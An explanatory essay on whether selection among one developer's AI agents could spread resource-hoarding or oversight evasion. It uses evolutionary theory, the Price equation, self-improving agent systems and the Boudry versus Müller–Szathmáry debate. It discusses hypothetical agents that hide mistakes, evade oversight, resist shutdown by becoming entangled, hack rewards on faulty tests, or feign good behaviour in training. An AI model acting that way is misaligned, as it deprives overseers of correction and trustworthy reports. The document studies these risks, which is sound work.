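# Selection among AI agents run by a single developer

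## The question and why rivalry usually carries the argument

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little step-by-step direction. A developer can run many of them at once, copying the ones that do well, giving them more work and retiring the rest. If copies resemble their originals, this produces selection, in which a trait becomes more common because its carriers leave more copies or last longer than others. Some researchers expect selection to favour agents that gather resources and escape oversight, meaning evaluation, monitoring and correction by the people responsible for them. They fear disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to steer the economy, the state and their own future.

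Most versions of this argument depend on rivalry. In these versions, firms and states hand control to AI because others will overtake them if they don't. It is much less clear what happens when there are no rivals.

Suppose one company develops all the advanced AI in the world. No other firm or state is close to building its own, so the company can run another month of tests, or switch a product off, without falling behind a competitor. It runs a hundred thousand agents, which do jobs such as writing software, managing warehouses, and checking other agents' work. Every week the company's staff, or AI systems acting for them, decide which agents to keep, which instructions and stored memories to reuse, and whose work to train the next model on. Could agents that hoard computing power or hide their mistakes become more common even though nobody at the company wants them?

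An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions and working memory. A subagent is an instance that another instance starts and directs to do part of a task. An automated firm is a business unit in which AI agents make the decisions; in this case, one developer owns all the units. Outside rivalry is competition between separate developers, firms or states, and the case assumes there is none.

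If the argument depends entirely on outside rivalry, then a treaty, a merger of the leading developers or a single public project would remove this danger, though it might create others. If some selection continues within a single developer, those measures would leave part of the danger for somebody to manage.

### Competition as the missing mechanism

The idea that technology follows a course nobody chose is much older than AI. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several scholars described technology almost as an agent. Langdon Winner called it autonomous, Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the functional way of doing things that people adopt under pressure. A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, objected that close study of any invention finds only people with interests and ideas making decisions. If people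 make all the decisions, what pushes them in the same direction?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that the answer is military and economic competition. He restated this in a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People can ignore a new technology for as long as everyone else does. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In Dafoe's version of an old saying, technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This also accounts for the constructivists' findings. Wars are rare at the scale of a single workshop or decade, so a historian working at that scale will see people's choices but hardly ever the competition that limits them.

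Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for roughly two centuries Japan did without a technology that its neighbours were improving. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe chose the case because it is unusually clean, and he grants that most are not, since people absorb outside pressure long before a foreign force arrives. One hand-picked case cannot show how often competition decides the outcome, but it does illustrate the half of the mechanism that matters most here, which is that a single authority could refuse a useful technology and sustain that refusal while the sea kept rivals away.

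Selection does not necessarily stop when rivals disappear. Dafoe places competition between societies within a wider scheme of selection at several levels, with environmental limits above it and culture and psychology below. He also borrows the idea of vicarious selection from the history of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel, which stands in for the air outside, and discard the bad ones there instead of building and crashing whole planes. A developer's tests similarly eliminate some agents before deployment. Dafoe does not take the comparison that far, but it suggests that a lack of rivals might both help and hurt. The developer has more time to design good tests, but it has no competitor whose success would reveal that its tests were bad.

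### What rivalry does in the arguments about AI

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set out the fullest evolutionary argument about AI in 2023. He argues that companies will adapt agents to their own needs and give them different limits. A careful company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one might only tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so on average it will do better at its task. Companies that use such agents grow, others imitate them, and the limits weaken across the whole population. Meanwhile, people check the agents' work less and less, because checking is slow and the agents are usually right. Hendrycks writes that in this transfer of control, "the driving force will be competition, be it economic or national". Critics reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed farm animals. This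 objection concerns what a developer's choices select for.

Hendrycks tells an optimistic story before the gloomy one. A laboratory named OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it at a reasonable price, so others have little reason to develop their own. OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google has dominated search. Its researchers are trustworthy and power does not corrupt them, and their intentions shape most or all of the world's human-level agents. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable, but in the story a single dominant developer is a way out of selection. He makes a similar general point elsewhere, that natural selection depends on competition and that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart it.

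But OpenMind differs somewhat from the company with a hundred thousand agents because it sells to governments and corporations, which presumably keep competing with one another and adapting what they buy. The optimistic story therefore keeps much of the rivalry and assumes that the developer's good intentions will withstand it. The one-company case removes the rivalry, which should make the escape easier.

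Yet one of Hendrycks's own examples works without any rivalry between owners. He imagines two AI systems, one simple to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. The first is more likely to be gone in a year. This requires only an operator who sometimes switches things off and minds the inconvenience, and a monopolist has operators like that too. Competition between firms for customers is different from competition between variants for a limited number of places in a population, so ending the first does not by itself end the second.

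*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar worry without assuming that any AI system plots or seizes power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and people lose the leverage that being needed gave them.

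Competition explains why nobody simply declines to hand control to AI. Firms that keep humans in charge fall behind firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from other states. The version of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, appeared as *Position* with a summary for lay readers, which includes the sentence "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." That sentence has no obvious application to a developer with no rivals to displace it. The other half of the argument, about institutions that no longer need people, might also hold under a single developer. But that half is about incentives, and it could be true even if no agent ever left more copies than another.

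Critics still ask what mechanism would drive such scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers what its subtitle calls a mechanism-based critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. The question is harder to answer when there is only one company, because that rules out rivalry between companies, the mechanism most authors would name first.

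### Selection without separate owners

Whether anything can replace rivalry depends on what selection requires. The usual reference is the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes Lewontin's three-part statement as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject, then offers two reformulations. Its three conditions are that individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), that some kinds survive and reproduce at a higher rate than others (differences in fitness), and that offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Strictly, Lewontin's wording of the third condition is that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

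Variation, fitness and heredity all apply to AI agents with little adjustment. A variant is a version of an agent that differs from others in some trait it can pass on, and a lineage is a variant together with its copies and modified descendants. Fitness is the average number of copies or successors a variant leaves per generation. Heredity is the degree to which successors resemble the agents they were copied from or learned from.

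Some arithmetic shows how the conditions work together. Let $p$ be the share of agents that carry a trait, and let $w$ be the carriers' fitness divided by everyone else's. If successors always match their originals, the share after one round of copying is

$$p' = \frac{pw}{pw + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 100,000 agents carry the trait, the total stays fixed, and carriers leave 10 per cent more successors than other agents in each weekly round, so that $w = 1.1$. After one round their share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, a change too small for a manager to notice. Carriers become the majority in the 49th round, a little under a year later, and after 100 rounds they make up more than 99 per cent of the population. Without heredity, each new agent has the same 1 per cent chance of the trait whichever agent it was copied from, and the share stays at about 1 per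 cent however uneven the copying is.

This calculation does not depend on the number of companies, and Lewontin's conditions do not require separate owners. A hospital trust that owns every ward in a city can still breed resistant bacteria in them, even though it doesn't want to. The question arises because rivalry between owners is only one source of differences in fitness, and the conditions allow others.

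The conditions also allow a reassuring answer. They determine whether a population will change but not in which direction, so the trait that spreads could just as well be tidy code or honest reporting. A sole owner influences $w$ because it decides, or at least tries to decide, which agents leave successors. It can hold $w$ at or below 1 for any trait that it can detect and cares to act on. The 10 per cent advantage in the example is an assumption, and most of the dispute is about whether hoarding or evasion would ever have an advantage.

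An agent can go wrong in two other ways that look much like selection. The first is ordinary learning. Suppose an agent earns credit for each customer complaint it closes, discovers that it earns the same credit for closing complaints unsolved, and keeps doing that. One agent has learned a bad habit, but no variant has become more common relative to the others. Selection would begin if the company liked the agent's figures and loaded its stored memory into a thousand new instances.

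Reasoning can also lead an agent to seek resources. An agent with almost any large goal can work out that money, computing power and freedom from interruption would help it, a tendency AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. It could reach this conclusion in its first hour of running, with no ancestors or copies. Selection doesn't require such insight. An agent whose logs are so long that reviewers skip them may outlast a terser one without aiming to avoid review. The two explanations therefore need different evidence. One alarming transcript can reveal a bad habit or a bad plan, but a claim of selection needs a record of which agents left successors and whether those successors kept the trait.

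An analysis of the company with a hundred thousand agents should therefore start with what the company copies, what varies and what successors inherit. It should then cover what the company's choices reward and when evasion or resource-gathering would give an agent an advantage. Experiments with running populations of agents can test the resulting expectations. The remaining questions are how far a single owner could suppress such selection and whether the selection it failed to suppress could disempower anyone.

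## Checking what is copied, what varies and what is inherited

The company with a hundred thousand agents builds each one from a model, instructions, memory, tools and code. It can copy any of these without the others, so whether a trait can spread depends on which part carries it.

### What a developer copies

Every instance runs on weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can also train a finished model a little further on narrower material, such as warehouse records. This produces a fine-tuned version, whose differences from the original often fit in a small add-on file called an adapter.

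The other parts are outside the weights. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model reads before each job. A memory file holds an agent's notes from earlier jobs, and a skill library holds procedures that agents can load as needed. The agent's code connects the model to its tools and controls what input the model receives at each step.

| What the company copies | Where differences come from | What a successor receives |
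|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Separate training runs, or different moments in one run | The whole file, exact to the last digit |
| Fine-tuned versions and adapters | Different extra training material | The altered weights, until a new base model replaces them |
| System prompts | Edits by staff or by other agents | The full text |
| Memory files | Each agent's own jobs | Some or all of the notes, often as a summary |
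| Skill libraries | Agents that add or revise procedures | Whichever skills the successor loads |
| Agent code | Edits by programmers or by the agents themselves | The full code |
| Notes shared between agents | Anything that any agent writes | Whatever each reader picks up |
| Procedures of automated firms | Local changes to approvals, staffing and budgets | A written template, plus the habits of any agents that move across |

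All instances of one model have identical weights, so selection among them cannot act on the weights. Copying errors hardly change this, because a company can compare files and throw away a faulty copy. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that DNA replication makes about one error in 100,000 letters before cells proofread and repair the copy. They leave open whether variation in AI will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. Within one company, nearly all variation should come from deliberate edits and from learning. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because they reproduce at different rates but do not mutate. A hundred thousand instances with the same weights, the same prompt and empty memories would be a marginal case for much the same reason.

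Instances with identical weights still behave differently, partly because they are given different jobs and partly because the software chooses each word with some randomness. Most of these differences disappear when the instance stops. They can spread only if something records them, such as a memory file that a manager loads into new instances.

This kind of inheritance can be imprecise. Godfrey-Smith points out that inheritance is accurate enough for selection if offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. A summary that drops half of an agent's notes may still meet that test.

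The weights do vary between model generations. The company chooses which checkpoint to release and which agents' transcripts to train the next model on. Training on transcripts can move a habit from memory files into the weights, and every instance of the next model would then start with it. Such a model might learn from a hundred thousand agents at once, so nobody could identify its parents. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) discusses the same difficulty with songs and political opinions, which people pick up from many others and keep revising in conversation. Without identifiable parents, it is hard to say what anyone's fitness is. Notes that agents share and rewrite together have this problem too.

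A subagent's parent is easier to identify because it is the agent that started it. If a subagent starts others, it may pass on some of the wording of its own instructions. No manager has to approve each step, so the company's staff no longer make all the copying decisions, though the company still owns everything involved.

### Systems that keep their best variants

Developers already run this process deliberately on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, keeps a population of computer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs in each generation, an evaluator scores the results, and the best of them become the next parents. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, the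 first program and the evaluator, and only correct programs with top scores return to the database. The database ranks programs on measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some when it is full, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025).

The language model stays the same, so all the heritable variation is in the programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which built on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, notes that AlphaEvolve's search relies on the model's existing abilities, with no training on the problem.

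The method also works on instructions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) applied OpenEvolve to a file containing a scoring rubric and additional guidance for grading agents' work. The system kept a population of 30 versions and an archive of 15 elite ones. A company could use the same method to improve the prompts of agents that check other agents' work, so an inventory of what it copies should include those prompts.

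*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents reproduce. The system started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studied logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The underlying language model stayed frozen, so only the code could pass from parent to offspring.

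An archived agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its test score and fell with the number of working offspring it already had, but never fell to zero. The system added a new agent to the archive if its code ran and it could still edit code, and discarded it otherwise. Over the run, performance on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in later agents did not improve the modification process. In the other, there was no archive, and the system always built on its latest agent. The full system outperformed both, which suggests that keeping and choosing among variants contributed to the gains. The improvements also carried over to other language models. A lineage of agent code can therefore continue after a company replaces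 the model it began with, and the replacement may not remove old habits.

Newer systems give agents more control over the process or judge them differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to generate instructions for improvement, but agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also rewrite that procedure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure of whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). Earlier systems, by default, produced each candidate with a single request to a model, whereas in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) a persistent agent experiments on a candidate program before submitting it for formal evaluation.

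These are all breeder settings, in which people set the criteria and either choose which AI systems to copy or write the rule for choosing them. In an ecosystem setting, AI systems spread according to their own success, without central control of copying. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change their own code, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. One team owned every agent, so the experiment confirms that selection can operate without rivalry between owners. It is weaker evidence about hoarding or evasion, because the score measured coding ability and the run lasted only 80 rounds.

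### Patterns inside a model

Training can also select for a trait before the company copies anything. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the weights shift so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats this as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. One of the paper's examples is a pattern that makes the model grab when it sees trash near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens the circuits responsible and the pattern gains influence. In principle, a researcher could measure this influence by disabling the pattern and checking how much the model's choices change.

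Mallen and Shlegeris predict which patterns will gain influence by tracing how behaviour leads to selection. They consider a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from a second model. A pattern that aims to pass the correct tests does fairly well. A pattern that also passes the faulty tests and gets a high score from the second model does better, even though the developer never wanted either behaviour.

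Very different motivations could produce equally high scores in this simple case. A model might be motivated by the reward itself or by influence after deployment. It might have a distant goal and behave well in training because deployment would help it reach that goal. Or it might have a set of narrow habits that happen to produce the rewarded behaviour. The company could not use high scores alone to distinguish between these models, which might act very differently once deployed.

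Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect the fittest pattern to win every time. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. What a model learns early may also limit what it tries later. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds an important point missing from the original account, that AI systems may change their motivations by reflecting on them.

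Nothing reproduces inside a single network, so this is selection in a looser sense than Lewontin's. It resembles another of Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases, in which empires or societies grow at different rates without distinct acts of reproduction. Reproduction happens afterwards, when the company copies the finished weights into every instance. A pattern could then go from no agents to all of them in a day, without any instance having done better than another.

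Patterns can also spread through memory. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a store that every instance can read and write, where some entries spread because of how they affect behaviour. They call current discussion of such cultural processes in advanced AI quite speculative.

### Separating selection from inheritance

A habit can become more common because its carriers leave more successors, or because successors differ from the agents they came from. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the two:

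$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $z$ is an agent's value for some trait. For a habit that agents either have or lack, $z$ can be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, so the average $\bar{z}$ is the share of agents with the habit, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that share over one generation. The number of successors an agent leaves is $w$, with average $\bar{w}$. The selection term, $\operatorname{cov}(w, z)$, is positive when carriers leave more successors on average than other agents. In the last term, $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of an agent's successors minus the agent's own value. This transmission term multiplies $\Delta z$ by the number of successors each agent leaves, then averages the result over all agents. It is zero if successors match their originals on average.

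Suppose that 10 per cent of the company's agents have the habit of asking for more budget. Managers copy them 1.1 times for every one copy of another agent. Average fitness is then

$$\bar{w} = 0.1 \times 1.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.01,$$

and the selection term is

$$\operatorname{cov}(w, z) = 0.1 \times 1.1 - 1.01 \times 0.1 = 0.009.$$

If every successor keeps its parent's habit, the transmission term is zero and the share rises by $0.009 / 1.01$, to about 10.9 per cent. If the advantage persists, carriers pass half the population in the 24th generation and 99 per cent in the 72nd. Twenty-four generations take less than six months if memory files are copied weekly, but 12 years if a generation means a new model every six months.

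Now suppose that every new agent starts from the original file, and that one in ten picks up the habit afresh whatever its predecessor did. Managers still create 1.1 new agents for each carrier. The successors of carriers now average 0.9 below their predecessors, while the successors of other agents average 0.1 above theirs. The transmission term is

$$0.1 \times 1.1 \times (-0.9) + 0.9 \times 1 \times 0.1 = -0.009,$$

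which exactly cancels the selection term. The change is zero, however many generations the company runs, and that makes restarting from one parent a possible safeguard.

Partial loss of a habit can reverse its spread. If a tenth of the carriers' successors lose the habit in each generation, the transmission term is $0.1 \times 1.1 \times (-0.1) = -0.011$, and the share falls from 10 to about 9.8 per cent. A rare habit spreads only if its copying advantage multiplied by the fraction of successors that keep it is above 1, and here $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. At this rate, the share takes 41 generations to halve. If only a twentieth lose the habit, the product is 1.045, and the share rises until the losses hold it at 45 per cent.

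The transmission term can also spread a habit without selection. Suppose all agents leave the same number of successors, carriers' successors always keep the habit, and 1 per cent of the other successors discover on their own that asking for budget is useful. The selection term is zero and the transmission term is $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, so the share again rises to 10.9 per cent. Copying different agents would help in the first case but not in this one, and a manager who watched only the share could not tell the two cases apart.

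Nettle found the same ambiguity in simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In a second, learners chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but learners simplified so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three trends looked almost identical. Nettle argues that transmission probably matters far more in human culture than in genetics, because people reshape what they learn while DNA mostly replicates. An agent that summarises another's notes is more like a human learner than like DNA, so a rise in an unwelcome habit is only weak evidence of selection until someone has counted the successors of agents with and without it.

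The equation describes a change that has already happened and does not predict the next one. The forecasts for the 24th and 72nd generations require the further assumption that the advantage stays at 1.1, but it might end if managers notice the bill. If the agents work inside competing teams or firms, the equation must also include a second level for selection between those groups.

Counting successors per generation can mislead as well. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that each split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. Both leave two offspring, but the first type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the second by about 1.41. Similarly, a prompt that managers reuse every week could overtake an equally popular one that they reuse every month. Godfrey-Smith also considers a population in which some types die faster and none reproduce. He is inclined to treat such culling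 as part of natural selection but not enough by itself. Switching off inconvenient agents changes the mix of those that remain, but the survivors pass nothing on until the company copies them.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions can hold to different degrees. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) reviews a 2009 book that places populations on a range from paradigm cases that can evolve new and useful structures to marginal ones. Godfrey-Smith's dimensions include how faithfully traits pass on, how much variation there is, how strongly individuals compete, and whether small changes in a trait produce small changes in fitness. They also include how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics, such as limb length, rather than on accidents such as lightning.

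The company's agents would score high on some dimensions and lower on others. Their prompts and code are copied exactly, so even a slight advantage can accumulate. But one changed line of code may do nothing, while another stops the agent from working, so fitness can change abruptly. An agent may also have good figures because it was given an easy warehouse. If managers don't correct for that, they will often copy agents that were merely lucky, and selection on any real trait will be weaker.

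Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that the evolution of AI is far from the paradigm case. Developers share improvements between lineages, which mixes lines of descent and weakens selection. They also redesign systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection mostly works by small steps. Most importantly, intelligent designers, who may later include AI systems, foresee some of the effects of their changes. Boudry and Friederich conclude that meeting Lewontin's minimal conditions does not justify expecting the selfishness that blind selection often produces in animals.

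That is a fair objection to reasoning directly from animals to AI, but it does not rule out selection. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can work on variation that somebody has directed, and sees no important theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection within biology. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports his further argument that transmission that depends on intelligence is less Darwinian in its details, but that selection can still help to explain complex traits, because once a useful trait is common, more individuals are in a position to discover the next improvement. For example, if 50,000 agents know how to get extra budget, any one of them could find a better way.

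Some traits need a more Darwinian population than others. A habit of asking for more budget can be passed on as one sentence in a memory file, so even a marginal Darwinian process could spread it. An elaborate method of escaping oversight would need either many small inherited steps or an agent clever enough to devise most of it at once. In the second case, selection would explain why the method spread but not where it came from.

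We can also ask whether an automated firm reproduces at all. Godfrey-Smith has a second set of dimensions for reproduction in collectives, such as animals made of cells or termite colonies: how far reproduction passes through a narrow bottleneck, how separate the reproductive parts are from the rest, and how integrated the new individual is. A warehouse business that the company sets up from one template has a narrow bottleneck. If the company instead splits an old business in two, with all its agents and memories, parent and offspring are much harder to tell apart.

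O'Connor doubts that single numbers can place a population on such dimensions, and Godfrey-Smith falls back on rough scores such as "high" and "low". This doubt applies strongly to AI agents, whose code may be copied perfectly while their shared notes barely persist. Calling their heredity "medium" would describe neither the code nor the notes. It makes more sense to assess heredity for one trait and one route of inheritance at a time.

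### How inherited learning changes the speed

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in a 2026 paper that evolvable AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides a mathematical model of how much difference this makes.

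In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only those whose action suits the current state of the environment reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the fraction choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. Lo and Zhao then change the environment, so that an action that used to succeed 40 per cent of the time succeeds 60 per cent of the time. One individual in 10,000 already has the mix that suits the new environment, and the others have the old mix. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations the population takes to recover 99 per cent of the growth it is losing.

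When behaviour never changes within a lineage, the rare, well-adapted lineage has to take over, which takes about 145 generations on average. If the poorly adapted lineage learns, closing a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result, the average falls to 22. In the third version, the poorly adapted lineage first tries a variant that closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and then learns as before. That takes 6.2 generations, or 3.9 if it tries ten variants each time and keeps the best.

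Much of the delay in the first case comes from the rarity of the well-adapted lineage. By the model's formula, once that lineage is rare enough, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. Under the other two mechanisms, the expected time has an upper limit however rare the lineage is, because the rest of the population can improve without it.

These numbers depend on assumptions that favour learning, including that every attempt moves in the right direction. If learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap in each generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run. Lo and Zhao also show that when the evaluator is faulty, extra search speeds up movement towards the wrong target.

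Inherited learning also weakens selection. As the poorly adapted lineage improves, the other loses its advantage, and in the long run the speed of change depends only on learning and search. In the Price equation, the change moves from the selection term to the transmission term, so fast change alone is not evidence of strong selection. A habit that the company's agents can learn and pass on may therefore become common much sooner than the 24th generation.

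### A checklist for the company

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a short reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, proposes adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI. The assessment would cover the whole system around a model and examine five properties. For the company with a hundred thousand agents, the findings might be as follows.

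1. Can the system create new instances? It can, since staff start them every week. The concern is greater if agents can start subagents that start others.
2. Does anything heritable persist? Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies all count. Wiping the memory files would still leave the others.
3. What produces variation? Agents that rewrite their own prompts or build tools supply it continually, while fine-tuning and merging models supply it in larger steps.
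4. What does the selecting? Rana and Singh list rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion. A company without rivals may feel less market pressure, but the other items remain.
5. What can the agents reach? Browsers, cloud computers, robots and the workflows of institutions all extend what a successful variant could do.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also update the model without resetting the environment. Reviewing only the model before release would miss most of these changes.

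The letter presents no data. It calls for measurable thresholds, but most of those it suggests are prohibitions or required safeguards. For example, agents could not acquire cloud computing autonomously or deploy themselves without supervision, and variants would have to be signed and revocable by the developer. None of these measures would detect a harmless-looking habit spreading through approved copies.

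Its proposal for lineage records comes closer. Developers would record the history of prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. To apply the Price equation to the budget-seeking habit, the company would also need to count how many of each memory file's successors still led agents to ask for more budget.

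## What the developer's choices select for

A record of successors would show which habits the company's copying had favoured, but only afterwards. Predicting those habits requires knowing how the company chooses agents to copy. The most reassuring argument about selection among AI agents is that the company controls copying as a breeder would, so the agents should turn out roughly as people want.

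### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make AI selfish, as Hendrycks expects it to. A population can meet the conditions whether a hard winter or a farmer determines which animals breed. In the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, an animal that grabs food and protects itself will nearly always leave more offspring. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conclusion depends on this blind kind of selection, although his premise, that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, covers every kind.

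One way to predict which traits will spread is to ask who controls reproduction. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its breeding. House cats barely qualify, because most choose their own mates. Where people have control, the outcome depends on what they want. Breeders wanted many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, so they killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This process satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it made the dogs less selfish.

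Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in the same position. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models and copying itself. Developers will presumably try to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful, so those traits should reduce a system's chance of leaving successors, other things being equal. Among the company's agents, hoarding and evasion would then have a relative fitness $w$ below 1.

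Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction, just as people have bred fighting dogs that sometimes attack their owners. A sole developer that wanted agents that acquire as much property as possible would probably get such agents. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AI that copies itself without supervision. Such systems would have "gone feral", and if they also varied, blind selection could resume and put human societies in grave danger.

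This argument fits the company with no rivals better than any real developer, since nobody outside that company copies anything. But the lack of rivals also weakens part of the case for the argument. Boudry and Friederich answer the worry that markets will breed dangerous AI by pointing to aviation, which became much safer in a competitive industry. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the legal settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. A sole developer has less reason to cut corners on safety, but it may also lose less if it does. It may still have to answer to regulators and courts, but its customers cannot switch to a more careful supplier.

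### The exchange over breeders and ecosystems

The distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings comes from an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The researchers think breeder settings are less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, which would make the one-company case the safer of the two.

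But they do not find the comparison with farm animals reassuring. A figure caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their main reason. Farmers have selected for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect their control over an animal's reproduction. But developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are cleverer.

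A sole developer would want capable agents too. Selecting for usefulness can reduce its control over them, even if they aren't highly intelligent. For example, a company that prefers agents to finish their jobs without asking for help also selects for less oversight, because its staff have fewer occasions to notice and correct mistakes.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades, and that the programs now far surpass grandmasters but are no harder to control. That is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas the company's agents send messages, spend money and write the notes that their successors inherit. Greater ability therefore gives these agents more influence over what happens next, whatever they want.

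Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed central control. Anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, and a platform may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through uncoordinated and often unconscious decisions. Because their wishes differed, they bred dogs in many directions, and a similar diversity among AI users should make it less likely that all AI ends up selfish.

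The objection about central control mostly doesn't apply to a single developer. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three researchers want central human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete", and a single company is closer to that than any open market. But Boudry's answer is also much less convincing here. A single developer may apply one set of criteria to every lineage, and then nobody else's preferences offset a mistake in those criteria. The point about later stages of selection still partly applies, because the team that trains the model, the sales department and the warehouse managers may each prefer different agents.

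Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he argued that the estimate of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime was overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. They reasoned that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behavior, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures, and that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability adds to the risk. Both points apply whether there is one developer or many.

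Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but breeders also had unpleasant surprises. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A bad potato variety harms the people who grow and eat it, but other varieties remain, whereas a comparable fault in the company's base model would be in all hundred thousand agents at once.

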